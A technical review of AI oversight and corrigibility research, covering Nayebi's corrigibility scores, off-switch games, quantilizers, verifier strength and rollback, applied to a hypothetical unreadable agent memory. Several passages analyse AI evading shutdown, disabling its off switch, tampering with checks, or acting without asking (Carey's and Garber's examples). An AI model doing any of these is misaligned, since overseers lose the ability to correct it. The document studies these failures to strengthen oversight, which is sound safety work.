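Overseers who want to rank the dimensions without refusing every unmeasured change can use a lexical rule. They compare two options on the most important dimension first and look at the next only if the options tie. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

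*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that an AI system should rank an instruction to shut down lexically above its other tasks, so that no amount of task reward can compensate for evading shutdown. Ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, which means that enough small gains eventually exceed any fixed amount. If obeying the instruction had a finite value under such utilities, a large enough task reward would outweigh it.

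Ranking security strictly above repairs works poorly when a violation is possible but not certain. The company would have to reject a change that doubled the number of repairs if it carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of a security fault. By the same reasoning, a person who ranked "never risk killing anyone" strictly first could never drive a car. The number of repairs would also matter only when two versions of an agent were exactly equal on security, which almost never happens.

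*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reviews ways researchers have softened the rule. Gábor and colleagues studied thresholds above which further improvement on a higher objective no longer counts. Wray and colleagues allow a specified loss on a higher objective to improve a lower one. The company could similarly require the chance of a security fault to stay below 1% and then choose the version with the most repairs. That requirement is a probability cap, so the objections to caps apply here too.

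A system can also enforce a priority by removing forbidden actions from the available options, which researchers call action masking. This avoids having to set a penalty large enough to deter them. An approval gate works this way because a refused candidate cannot run, however high its score, but someone must first know which candidates to forbid.

### Nayebi's ranking of oversight above reward

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to get the effect of a lexical rule from a weighted sum. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In Nayebi's model, the agent may act without asking, wait for a human to approve or shut it down, or switch itself off. It receives five separate scores. The weights below are one set that meets Nayebi's conditions when the task score runs from −1 to 1 and any side effect counts as −1:

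| Score | What earns it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or switching off without it | 7 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch stays as likely to work as before, down to −1 otherwise | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Caution | 0 if the agent's action leaves other goals as achievable as before, down to −1 otherwise | 3 |
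| Task | Between −1 and 1 | 1 |

An agent that waits but does as badly as possible on everything else scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. An agent that acts without approval but does as well as possible on everything else scores −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. So waiting is better no matter how valuable the task is. Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, the best policy in a single round always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and only then pursues the task.

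The gaps between the weights must be larger if side effects can be small. If the smallest possible side effect counts as −0.01, the weight on caution must be more than 200 times the weight on the task. If side effects can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is enough.

Nayebi also allows for errors in learning the scores and in choosing actions. The chance of a violation is at most a constant times the total error. For the weights above, the constant is 7/3, so a total error of 0.03 allows a violation in up to 7% of cases. The theorem requires a limit on the learning error in every possible situation, although the abstract describes that error as an average. A score that is accurate on typical jobs but badly wrong on one in a million does not meet this requirement.

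Because the construction is still a weighted sum, a large enough task reward can outweigh a small probability of harm. For example, if a change has a 3% chance of disabling the off switch and the switch has a weight of 5, the risk lowers the expected score by 0.15, while a better task score can add up to 2. Nayebi's proof does not cover this case because it relies on the assumption that the switch stays safe whenever the agent waits. That assumption may fail if a human approves a self-modification without knowing that it damages the switch.

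Nayebi also proves that the human benefits on average, provided that the human shuts the agent down whenever going ahead has a lower expected value than stopping. This assumes that the overseer can already tell which option has the higher expected value, which is the question the overseer needs to answer. In the paper's example of what can go wrong, going ahead is worth −2 and stopping is worth −1, so a human who approves everything gets −2 even from a perfectly corrigible agent. With the compressed memory, a corrigible agent would ask for approval and answer truthfully, but the reviewers would still have to decide what to do about a risk of 1% to 10%.

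The guarantees get much weaker over many steps:

- The agent must care very little about the future. Nayebi allows it to value the next step's rewards at up to a third of the present step's. Working through the same inequalities with the weights in the required order gives a limit of only one eleventh. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards for more patient agents but does not work out how.
- The bound on violations grows quickly. Over ten steps, even at a third, it is about 30,000 times the agent's error, multiplied by a further constant that depends on the weights.
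- The proof of net benefit requires the task score to be at least its own maximum in every safe situation. Even then, the bound allows no error at all.

These problems concern what the proofs establish, but an agent built this way might behave better than the bounds suggest. Nayebi acknowledges that the measures of honesty and side effects have worked only on short chats, and lists code generation among the settings that need more work.

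In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi adds a penalty for any change to the agent's own five scores or their weights. The compressed memory would not trigger the penalty, because it can change what the agent does without changing the scores.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to remove the conflict between reward and correction so that neither has to outrank the other. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could block future updates to its goals without losing any reward, and it chooses the action with the highest prediction, one step at a time. Since it already counts the reward it would get with updates blocked, it gains nothing by blocking them. Hudson reports corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models prompted with the idea. Like Nayebi's proposal, this makes an agent more willing to accept an overseer's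 decision but doesn't help the overseer make it.

### The cost of refusal and the burden of proof

If ten proposals like the compressed memory each have a 1% chance of a fault, refusing all ten leaves the company worse off by an average of 60 units a quarter. If the chance is 10%, refusing them leaves it better off by an average of 120. Vetoing a change because its side effects are unknown can also leave a known problem in place, such as a security hole the change would have closed.

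Even fairly good verifiers reject a lot of good work. In Wang and Qi's tests on airline tasks, a language-model judge wrongly failed 21% of the successful attempts and wrongly passed 10% of the unsuccessful ones. A check that compared the agent's actions with a reference list wrongly failed 12% and wrongly passed 21%. The two agreed with the trusted reference almost equally often overall, so a single figure for verifier strength would not show this difference in their errors. A company that loses far more from a false approval than from a false rejection should prefer the judge. However, the judge's mistakes came from only three tasks, so its error rates are rough.

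Moser and colleagues showed that an automatic gate which never approves a bad change must miss some good ones, so a better gate cannot entirely solve this problem. The overseer has to decide which side loses when the evidence is unclear. To show that the compressed memory is worthwhile, the agent's side must show that p is below 4%, while objectors must show that p is above 4% to establish that it is harmful. Neither side can do so with a range of 1% to 10%, so the change is rejected if the agent's side has the burden of proof and approved if the objectors have it.

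There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the agent here. The fault would do 25 times as much harm as the change would do good, so even under an expected-value rule, the reviewers need to be more than 96% confident that the memory is sound. The agent can also propose many versions with little effort, while objectors would have to investigate each one. And whoever designed the memory can make it readable more easily than the people who receive it. These reasons are weaker for a small wording change, and they partly reverse for an urgent security fix, where the current version is the one with a known fault.

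The agent's side may have to supply the evidence, but it should not also judge that evidence. The research agent that Ganesan describes can write its own verifiers. Before a verifier gains automatic approval, the system tests it on cases with known answers, replays the exploits an adversarial audit has found, and has the final result checked again independently and blind. Ganesan reports that two verifiers written by the human operator were also exploitable for a full round before anyone fixed them, so the people who judge the evidence need checking too.

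Limiting the damage from a fault can sometimes meet the burden without any new information about p. If the company could cap that damage at 50 units, the break-even probability would rise from 4% to 16%. The range of 1% to 10% would then lie below it, so the modification would pass even under maximin.

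## Limiting the harm a change can do without checking it fully

Reviewers who want to cap the damage from a fault need some way to enforce the cap. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit what an unchecked change can do. Each replaces the full check with a narrower one:

| Method | How it limits harm | What someone must verify instead |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Picks at random among good options from a trusted source | The average harm of options from that source |
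| Baseline bootstrapping | Keeps the incumbent's behaviour where data are thin | The measure of reward, and where the data are thin |
| Size limits | Refuse changes that are too complex or too far from a safe version | The limit on complexity, or the safe version's margin and sensitivity |
| Simplex architecture | Hands control to a simple backup before the system becomes unsafe | The backup, the switch and the boundary of safe states |

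### Quantilizers

The highest-scoring of many options may do harm that the score doesn't measure. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market even if doing so crashes the market. It also introduces Jessica Taylor's proposed remedy, the quantilizer.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which is a source of options that people already trust, such as changes written by a company's own engineers. It ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates the source. As q shrinks, it behaves more like a maximizer.

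Let D(a) be the probability that the source produces option a, and h(a) the hidden harm of that option, which is never below zero. The average hidden harm of the source is then c = Σ D(a)h(a). Keeping only the top fraction q makes each remaining option at most 1/q times as likely as before. Therefore

expected hidden harm ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × h(a) = c/q

Suppose c is 0.1 units and the top options bring an average benefit of 8 units. The bound stays at or below the benefit if 0.1/q ≤ 8, so q must be at least 0.0125. With 1,000 options, the quantilizer would pick at random from the best 13. This gives up fairly little benefit. If measured gains follow a bell curve, the average option in the top 1.25% is about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000.

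*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that if the overseer knows only c, no selection method has a better worst-case guarantee than the best quantilizer. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the figure for c. If a fault does 200 units of harm, a c of 0.1 means one faulty option in 2,000. By the 3/n rule, showing that faults are this rare takes about 6,000 audits without a fault.

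A quantilizer doesn't make an unsafe source of options safe. Suppose the agent itself generates the options and 3% of them are faulty. Then c is 6, and q must be at least 0.75 to keep the bound at or below 8, so the quantilizer can discard only the lowest-scoring quarter. If 5% are faulty, c is 10 and no value of q brings the bound down to 8.

The overseer must also count only harms when estimating c. If an audit measures the net hidden effect, hidden benefits can offset harms in the average, and the quantilizer may then discard the options with those benefits. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can be as large as g, the bound rises to c/q + g(1 − q)/q. If g is 1 unit, this raises it from 8 to 87. If hidden benefits have no limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, though imitating the source still has one.

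The bound applies to one choice. Over a series of changes the bounds add up, and the risk from harmful combinations can grow faster. If three particular changes are harmful only together, quantilizing each one separately with q at 0.0125 could make that combination 80³, or 512,000, times as likely as under the base distribution.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. A hopping robot, for example, was scored on how far it leaned forward, while the real goal was to stay up and move forward. On all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the flawed score did badly at the real goal. On the hopping task, a quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of human demonstrations clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. Its data came from 380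 recordings, so the top 1% left only about four to learn from.

### Keeping the incumbent's behaviour where data are thin

Baseline bootstrapping needs only the incumbent and a record of what happened when it acted. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, use such a record to learn a new policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The method has three steps:

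1. Count how often the record contains each action in each situation.
2. If the count is below a threshold N, copy the incumbent's probability for that action.
3. Give the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action has the highest estimated value, including its later consequences.

Suppose a coding agent has met a certain kind of failing test 40 times. It re-ran the test 24 times, edited the code 14 times and edited the test twice, in line with its usual probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%. If N is 10, the new policy will still edit the test 5% of the time, even if both attempts went well. The rest of the time, it will take whichever of the other two actions looks better.

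Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the incumbent by at most

(4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S/δ)) − estimated gain

where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, V the largest possible total reward and γ the value of the next step's reward relative to the present one's. A higher threshold shrinks the first term, but it also leaves fewer actions that the new policy can improve.

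At practical thresholds, the formula gives no useful guarantee. One of the paper's tests uses a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, where V is 1 and γ is 0.95. With N at 20 and δ at 0.05, the first term is about 128, but scores only range from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of each action in each situation. The evidence that a threshold of 5 to 20 is safe therefore comes from experiments.

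In those experiments, Laroche and colleagues repeated the learning process 100,000 times with different random records and examined the worst 1% of results. Ordinary learning beat the incumbent on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, because an action that had worked once or twice by luck looked reliable. Baseline bootstrapping almost always did at least as well as the incumbent on the grid, and did worse only when the records were very small and the threshold was low.

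How much benefit bootstrapping gives up depends on how good the incumbent policy is. In a second set of random environments, every other method became unsafe when the incumbent was already close to the best possible policy. When the incumbent was poor, ordinary learning was safer and performed better on average, and bootstrapping was too cautious when the record was small.

Several variants lessen this drawback. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a limit that allows larger changes where the estimates are more certain, and it keeps a guarantee. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) extends the method to cases where the overseer must estimate the incumbent's policy from the record. In another variant, Laroche and colleagues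 let the new policy take a thinly recorded action less often than the incumbent, but never more often. This was safer in most of their tests but has no guarantee. It might fail for a coding agent, where a rare action such as revoking a leaked password can be essential.

Baseline bootstrapping helps when data is scarce, but it can't make up for something the reward doesn't measure. If the reward leaves out security, a thousand records of an action won't show that it is insecure. A general-purpose agent also rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so the overseer has to count similar situations instead. Laroche and colleagues did this for a simulated helicopter using the distance between states. Software repositories have no such obvious measure, and two that look alike may differ in whether they hold customers' data.

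### Limits on capacity

An overseer can also restrict what kinds of change the agent may make. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, propose a Two-Gate rule, which approves a change only if it passes both of these tests:

- The error rate on a set of validation tasks falls by at least 2ε + τ.
- The new version belongs to a collection, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

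Capacity here means the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that members of the collection can label in every possible way. A collection with high capacity can fit almost any data, including noise. Capping it limits how far any member's measured error can be from its true error. With n validation tasks, and leaving out a constant factor, that distance is

ε = √((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

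If the measured errors of the incumbent and the candidate are each off by at most ε, the difference between them is off by at most 2ε. A measured improvement of 2ε + τ therefore means a true improvement of at least τ. The bound of ε holds for every member of the collection at once, so the overseer can reuse the same validation tasks for any number of changes, as long as the overseer set the thresholds without looking at those tasks.

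The margin limits the number of approvals. If a coding agent fails on 38% of tasks, the best version in the collection would fail on 10%, and the margin τ is 2 percentage points, the gate can approve at most 14 changes.

It also requires a lot of data. Suppose the agent may change only a 2,000-character (16,000-bit) instruction file, so K is at most 16,000. To approve an 8-point gain with τ at 2 points, ε must be 3 points, which takes about 18 million validation tasks. Using fresh tasks for every change, as Statistical Gödel Machines do, would take fewer tasks in total until the agent had proposed well over a thousand changes.

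Wang and colleagues warn that the capacity limit must apply to the whole collection of programs the agent could submit, not just to each version separately. A single finished program has no capacity in this sense, because it can label a set of examples in only one way. But if the agent can submit any program, the collection can fit any data. As with the statistical gates described earlier, the validation tasks must also match the agent's real work, and the agent must be unable to weaken the gate.

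A capacity limit prevents overfitting, but a harmful change can still fit within it. The instruction to bypass certificate checks in the Hyperagents experiment was short and would have used very little capacity. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) raise the related worry that a system can remain competent while corrections have less and less effect on it. A validation score may not show this.

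### Limits on distance from a safe version

The ball verifier that Scrivens contrasts with classifiers limits how far a change can move the system's weights. It starts from a version θ₀ that someone has shown to be safe with a margin m. For a robot, m could be the shortest distance between its path and any obstacle, across a fixed list of scenarios. Let L be the most that the path can shift per unit of change in the weights. The verifier approves a new version θ only if

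distance between θ and θ₀ < m/L

The path then shifts by less than L × m/L = m, so the robot cannot hit an obstacle in those scenarios. Once m and L are known, checking a candidate takes no further test runs. The guarantee fails if either number is wrong.

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, changing only 147,456 weights in small add-on modules. He counted a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value of 16.3, which left a margin of about 16.3. To estimate L, he changed the weights in 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five as a precaution, which gave 0.168. All 50 random changes he tested inside the ball were safe, while 8 of the 100 outside it were unsafe.

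These results are weaker than they look. The formula gives a radius of 16.3/0.168, or about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at half the length of the weight vector, which made it 2.53 in the experiment. The tests inside this smaller ball therefore provide little evidence about whether the estimated L is right. If any of the eight unsafe changes lay within 97 of the starting point, the estimate was too low even after he multiplied it by five.

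Testing random changes is also a poor way to find the most dangerous direction. With 147,456 weights, a random change of length 2.53 typically moves the weights only about 0.007 along any particular direction. Training moves them in directions that change the model's behaviour, so it could do much more damage over the same distance.

Scrivens also derives a limit on L from the network's equations instead of estimating it from samples. For GPT-2, this limit allows a change of only 0.00018 in each layer, or about three and a half training steps. His derivation includes the amount by which later layers can amplify a change, but this figure omits it, so the radius he can prove is probably even smaller.

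The experiment also limits only perplexity, and a model could predict text as well as before while leaking passwords. A distance limit could cover unmeasured harm if it applied to everything the agent does. Suppose someone proved that a change alters the probability of any outcome of any job by at most 0.1 percentage points. A fault that causes a loss of 200 units could then add at most 0.2 units to the expected loss per job, even if nobody knew what the fault was. But the same limit would prevent the rate of successful repairs from rising by more than 0.1 percentage points. An agent could make many such changes in a row, but the possible harm would grow with each one unless someone established a new safe starting point.

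### The simplex architecture

The simplex architecture limits harm while the changed system is running, so it can allow much larger changes. In the design described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001), the system normally runs on a complex controller that nobody has fully verified. A simple, verified controller serves as a backup, and a small program determines when to switch to it. The paper gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one that uses the older, well-understood control laws of the 747.

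The switching program relies on a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. Before each command from the complex controller takes effect, the program works out every state the command could lead to, allowing for disturbances and sensor errors. If all of them are inside the recovery region, it allows the command. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. A system that starts inside the region therefore stays there, whatever commands the complex controller sends.

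Suppose a warehouse robot is moving towards a wall at 4 metres per second, and the simple controller can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The robot needs 4 metres to stop. But if the program checks only every half second, the complex controller could speed the robot up to 5 metres per second before the next check. The robot would travel 2.25 metres in that time and then need another 6.25 metres to stop, so the program must be ready to switch when the wall is 8.5 metres away.

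This works because sensors can measure speed and distance, and engineers can calculate where the recovery region ends. If nobody can measure how close the system is to that boundary, the program cannot determine when to switch. Security often has no such boundary; for example, a coding agent can publish a password in one step, and no backup controller can make it secret again.

A company can sometimes limit the harm a change can do by restricting how the agent acts. For example, the agent could place database changes in a queue, and a small verified program could apply them only if there is a recent backup and fewer than 100 rows would change. This would block some legitimate large changes, but routine work could continue as before. The agent must not be able to edit the program or the backup.

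### Applying the limits to the compressed memory

A quantilizer would not help the company much, because the company has no collection of compressed memories with a known, low fault rate. A capacity limit is possible in principle, but if the memory takes up a megabyte, K could be as high as 8 million, and the same calculation as for the instruction file gives about 9 billion validation tasks. The ball verifier doesn't apply to the switch from plain-text notes to a block of numbers, because there is no meaningful distance between the two. It could at most limit later updates to a compressed memory that someone had already shown to be safe.

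The company could borrow the idea of baseline bootstrapping and use the new memory only in repositories where it has plenty of data, keeping the old notes elsewhere. Suppose those repositories account for 60% of the work. If the gain and the possible loss are spread evenly, the gain falls from 8 to 4.8 units and the loss from 200 to 120. The company would risk less money, but the decision would be no easier because the break-even fault probability is still 4%. The restriction makes the decision easier only if a fault is more likely to do damage in repositories where the company has little data.

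The simplex approach looks more promising here. A small program that the agent cannot change could run the security checks itself before any repair goes live. If this reduced the possible loss to 50 units but also blocked enough good repairs to cut the gain to 6, the break-even probability would be 12%. That is above the reviewers' upper estimate of 10%, so they could approve the memory even under maximin, as long as the gain did not fall below 5 units. They would also need evidence for the 50-unit figure, because the program would catch only faults its checks cover. If the memory led the agent to copy customers' data into log files, for instance, the repair might pass every check.

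## Reversibility and the value of waiting

A fault that gets past every check does less damage if someone notices it and the company can go back to the old notes. The reviewers may also be able to delay the decision until they know more. The calculations so far leave out both possibilities because they treat the choice between approval and refusal as final.

### What an irreversible choice gives up

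Economists first worked out the value of delaying a decision for irreversible choices, such as developing a piece of land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that someone who goes ahead gives up the chance to act on what they would have learned by waiting. The value of that chance is called the *quasi-option value*. An OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn more.

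Suppose that approving the compressed memory is permanent, because the company deletes the old notes, and that the chance of a fault is 3%. Suppose also that in three months a new method will let the reviewers read the memory and see whether it is faulty. Over two quarters, their options have these average values:

| Option | Average value |
|---|---|
| Refuse for good | 0 |
| Approve now | 2 + 2 = 4 |
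| Wait a quarter, then approve without reading the memory | 2 |
| Wait a quarter, read the memory and approve it if it is sound | 0.97 × 8 = 7.76 |

The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two, or 5.76 units. Under the exact rule in *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013), the reviewers should approve now only if the net value of doing so exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to approve later without learning anything. Here 4 is less than 5.76 + 2, so they should wait, although under the expected-value rule they would approve the memory today.

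Learning before a decision can't lower its average value. If U is the value of going ahead, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

On the left, the reviewers learn U first and go ahead only when it is positive, while on the right they must choose once for all cases. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, notes that this doesn't depend on risk aversion. He also treats quasi-option value as equivalent to the option value that Dixit and Pindyck derived for business investments, but Traeger shows that the two differ. In this example the Dixit–Pindyck value is 3.76, the amount by which waiting beats approving now.

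None of this forbids irreversible changes. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, which one then weighs against the costs as usual. If the chance of a fault were 1%, approving now would be worth 12 units and waiting only 7.92. The option to wait lowers the break-even probability of a fault from 4% to about 2%. Even when the chance of a fault is 3%, waiting is better only if the new method would find more than about 35% of faults.

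### Trying the change for a quarter

Waiting helped in that example because the reviewers could study the memory without using it. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. They contrast it with dependent learning, where the information comes only from going ahead, as when an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. If a fault in the memory appears only after months of real jobs, the reviewers can't discover it by waiting, and the case for a trial becomes stronger.

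A reversible trial can be worthwhile even when permanent approval is not. Suppose the chance of a fault is 5%. Each quarter is then worth 8 − 10 = −2 units on average, so approving the memory for two quarters is worth −4. Now suppose that the company keeps the old notes. If there is a fault, the company detects it by the end of the first quarter with probability d, and switches back. That avoids a second quarter worth 8 − 200 = −192 units, so

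value of the trial = −4 + 0.05 × 192 × d = −4 + 9.6d

This is above zero if d is above about 42%. At that detection rate, if nobody finds a fault in the first quarter, the chance that there is one falls from 5% to about 3%, so it makes sense to continue. Over a longer period the company needs a lower detection rate, because it takes the undetected risk of the first quarter only once. The threshold is about 28% over four quarters, and it never falls below 21%.

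A change that lowers d makes a trial of it less valuable. If the reviewers can read the agent's memory and would detect 60% of such faults within a quarter, the trial is worth 1.76 units. If they can't read it and d falls to 30%, the trial is worth −1.12 units, although the test scores and the chance of a fault haven't changed. The quarterly gain would have to rise from 8 to about 8.6 units to make up for this. A change that made the agent's reasoning harder to read could also lower d.

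The company could also use the new memory for only a tenth of its jobs in the first quarter, then for all of them in the second if it finds no fault. This cuts the expected loss in the first quarter from 2 units to 0.2, and the required detection rate to 23%. But a smaller trial may be less likely to detect a fault. If almost any sample of jobs would reveal the fault, d stays at 60% and the small trial is worth 3.56 units, about twice as much as the full one. If each job has the same small, independent chance of exposing the fault, a tenth of the jobs would expose it only about 9% of the time, and the trial isn't worth running. Fisher and Hanemann likewise say that the right amount of development depends on how quickly the information comes in. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* adds that some results about option value change when the choice is how much to do rather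 than whether to do it.

Overseers could also run the new memory on copies of real jobs and throw the repairs away. This turns dependent learning into independent learning, but it requires running each job twice. These trials would miss any damage that appears only once a repair is in use.

### The off-switch game

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that could install a change without asking. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a robot that wants to benefit a human should leave that human able to stop it. The robot has an action in mind but doesn't know its value to the human, U. It has three options:

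1. It can bypass the human and act, which is worth E[U] on average.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

A human who knows U and chooses well allows the action only if U is above zero. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], which by the inequality above is at least as much as the better of the other two options. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. For the compressed memory at 3%, acting is worth 2 units and waiting is worth 7.76. The difference is again 5.76, because in both cases someone finds out whether the memory is faulty before committing to it.

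The argument holds only if the robot is uncertain about U and treats the human's decision as evidence about it. A robot that expected the human to press the switch at random would gain nothing by waiting.

Mistakes by the human reduce the value of waiting. Suppose the reviewers reach the right verdict with probability r, whether the memory is sound or faulty. Waiting is then worth

0.97 × 8 × r − 0.03 × 192 × (1 − r) = 13.52r − 5.76

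Waiting is worth more than acting, which is worth 2 units, only if r, the probability that the reviewers judge correctly, is above about 57%. If the reviewers decided by coin toss, waiting would be worth 1 unit, and the agent would serve the company better by ignoring them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

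advantage of waiting = σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × P(override)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and an override is a decision that reverses the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is very unsure and the human's approval rises steeply with the action's value. The second is the value that would be lost to overrides if they were unrelated to U. For instance, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car has a clear task and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other kinds of belief and error.

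Designers could make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### When deferring is not the best choice

The game assumes that asking for human feedback does not reduce the payoff. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the game's main results depend on this assumption. In the compressed-memory example, a review that reduced the payoff by more than 5.76 units would outweigh the advantage of waiting, even if the reviewers never made a mistake.

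Garber and colleagues' own objection is that the human may not know everything the AI system knows. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows which of two versions of an operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. Each combination is equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
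|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best response is to allow the code only on version 2, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the version 1 code without asking and asks only about the version 2 code, the average payoff rises to 1.75. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational.

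Asking is always at least as good as not asking if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell them all of it. But Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, makes the assistant defer less in the best joint policy. An agent with an unreadable memory probably knows things that its reviewers don't, so the original guarantee doesn't apply to it.

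A more serious problem arises if the system is uncertain about the wrong things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a robot a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward formula. In half of those cases, the robot does something that loses the human 50 units. This lowers the average result by 2.5, and the human can never gain more than 2. An off switch doesn't help, because the robot's mistaken formula implies that obeying the switch would sacrifice a large reward. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can average 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, the average becomes negative again. Carey concludes that it is safer to rely on one small, verified shutdown mechanism than on the robot having no errors in its beliefs and goals.

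Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is also limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Some critics go further and argue that a system uncertain about human values will eventually learn all it can from watching people and then have no reason to defer. That may be harmless if its starting assumptions were right, since its judgement would by then be good. But if they were wrong, as in Carey's example, people would lose the off switch when they needed it.

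*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people make mistakes, a robot that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows their orders literally. This holds only if the robot has a good model of those preferences. An overseer who can't check the model has little reason to give up the off switch for that benefit.

### When a change can go live without a human

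The overseer is often an automated verifier, and few companies know how often theirs is right. Wang and Qi, whose autonomy rule was an earlier example of a veto, define two quantities that a platform can measure before it lets changes go live automatically.

*Verifier strength* is the Matthews correlation between the verifier's verdicts and those of a trusted reference. In their airline tests, the reference passed 38 of 80 attempts and failed 42. The language-model judge agreed on 30 of the passes and 38 of the failures, so its strength was

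(30 × 38 − 4 × 8)/√(34 × 46 × 38 × 42) ≈ 0.70

The 4 and the 8 are the judge's false passes and false failures, and the numbers under the root are the judge's and the reference's total passes and failures. Simple accuracy can be misleading. If 90% of attempts succeed, a verifier that passes everything is right 90% of the time but has zero strength.

*Recoverability* describes how easily the platform can undo a change, and has three parts:

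- Re-approval is 0 if the platform kept the old version, and 1 if someone or something has to write a new undo, which the same verifier must then approve.
- Restoration fidelity is the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the change.
- Blast radius is the share of test tasks whose outcome differs while the change is in use.

In these terms, Wang and Qi's rule requires a re-approval of 0 and a measured strength above a minimum. They require both because even a strong verifier makes some mistakes, which could be permanent without the old version. With easy rollback but a weak verifier, the platform would keep replacing one poor change with another.

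The first argument is too strong as a general claim. A good enough verifier can bring the chance of a fault below 2%, which was low enough in the example above to justify an irreversible change. The rule makes more sense as a safeguard for a platform that can't estimate such probabilities. Even then, it should require a measured detection rate as well as a stored copy, because in the two-quarter calculation the copy adds nothing if nobody ever has reason to use it.

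Wang and Qi have good evidence that verifiers need measuring. Their judge of training data, which had ignored imbalance in the deployed setting, gave the same score at every level of imbalance in 9 of 37 settings. All nine used the smallest of three judge models. That model was the judge in 33 of the 37 settings, so the count alone doesn't show that it caused the failure, but both larger models did respond to imbalance on identical inputs. The failure also depended on the agent and on how varied the data were, so Wang and Qi treat a strength score as out of date once the model, prompt or settings change. A more exact instruction, to score at most 0.10 if one source supplied more than half the data, worked in all 16 settings where it applied.

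The rest of the case for a minimum verifier strength is weaker. In Wang and Qi's simulation, weaker verifiers did not pick significantly worse changes. They tested only prompt edits from start to finish, did not test weight updates, and left out adversarial and misaligned agents. A misaligned agent might tamper with the stored copy, so the platform would have to keep that copy where the agent can't reach it.

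### What rollback restores and what it leaves behind

Wang and Qi found that restoring an agent's saved prompt worked as well as the agent's normal variation between runs allowed. When they ran the unchanged agent twice, 95% of the test tasks had the same outcome both times. After they changed the prompt and then restored the saved copy, the match with the original was again 95%.

Undoing a change by writing a new prompt worked less well. Wang and Qi hid the old prompt to simulate its loss and had an optimizer write three replacements. These matched the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, while two runs of the unchanged agent matched each other on 98% of the same tasks. The three replacements were very similar, so this is evidence about only one kind of undo. The platform's verifier rejected all three, so they would never have gone live.

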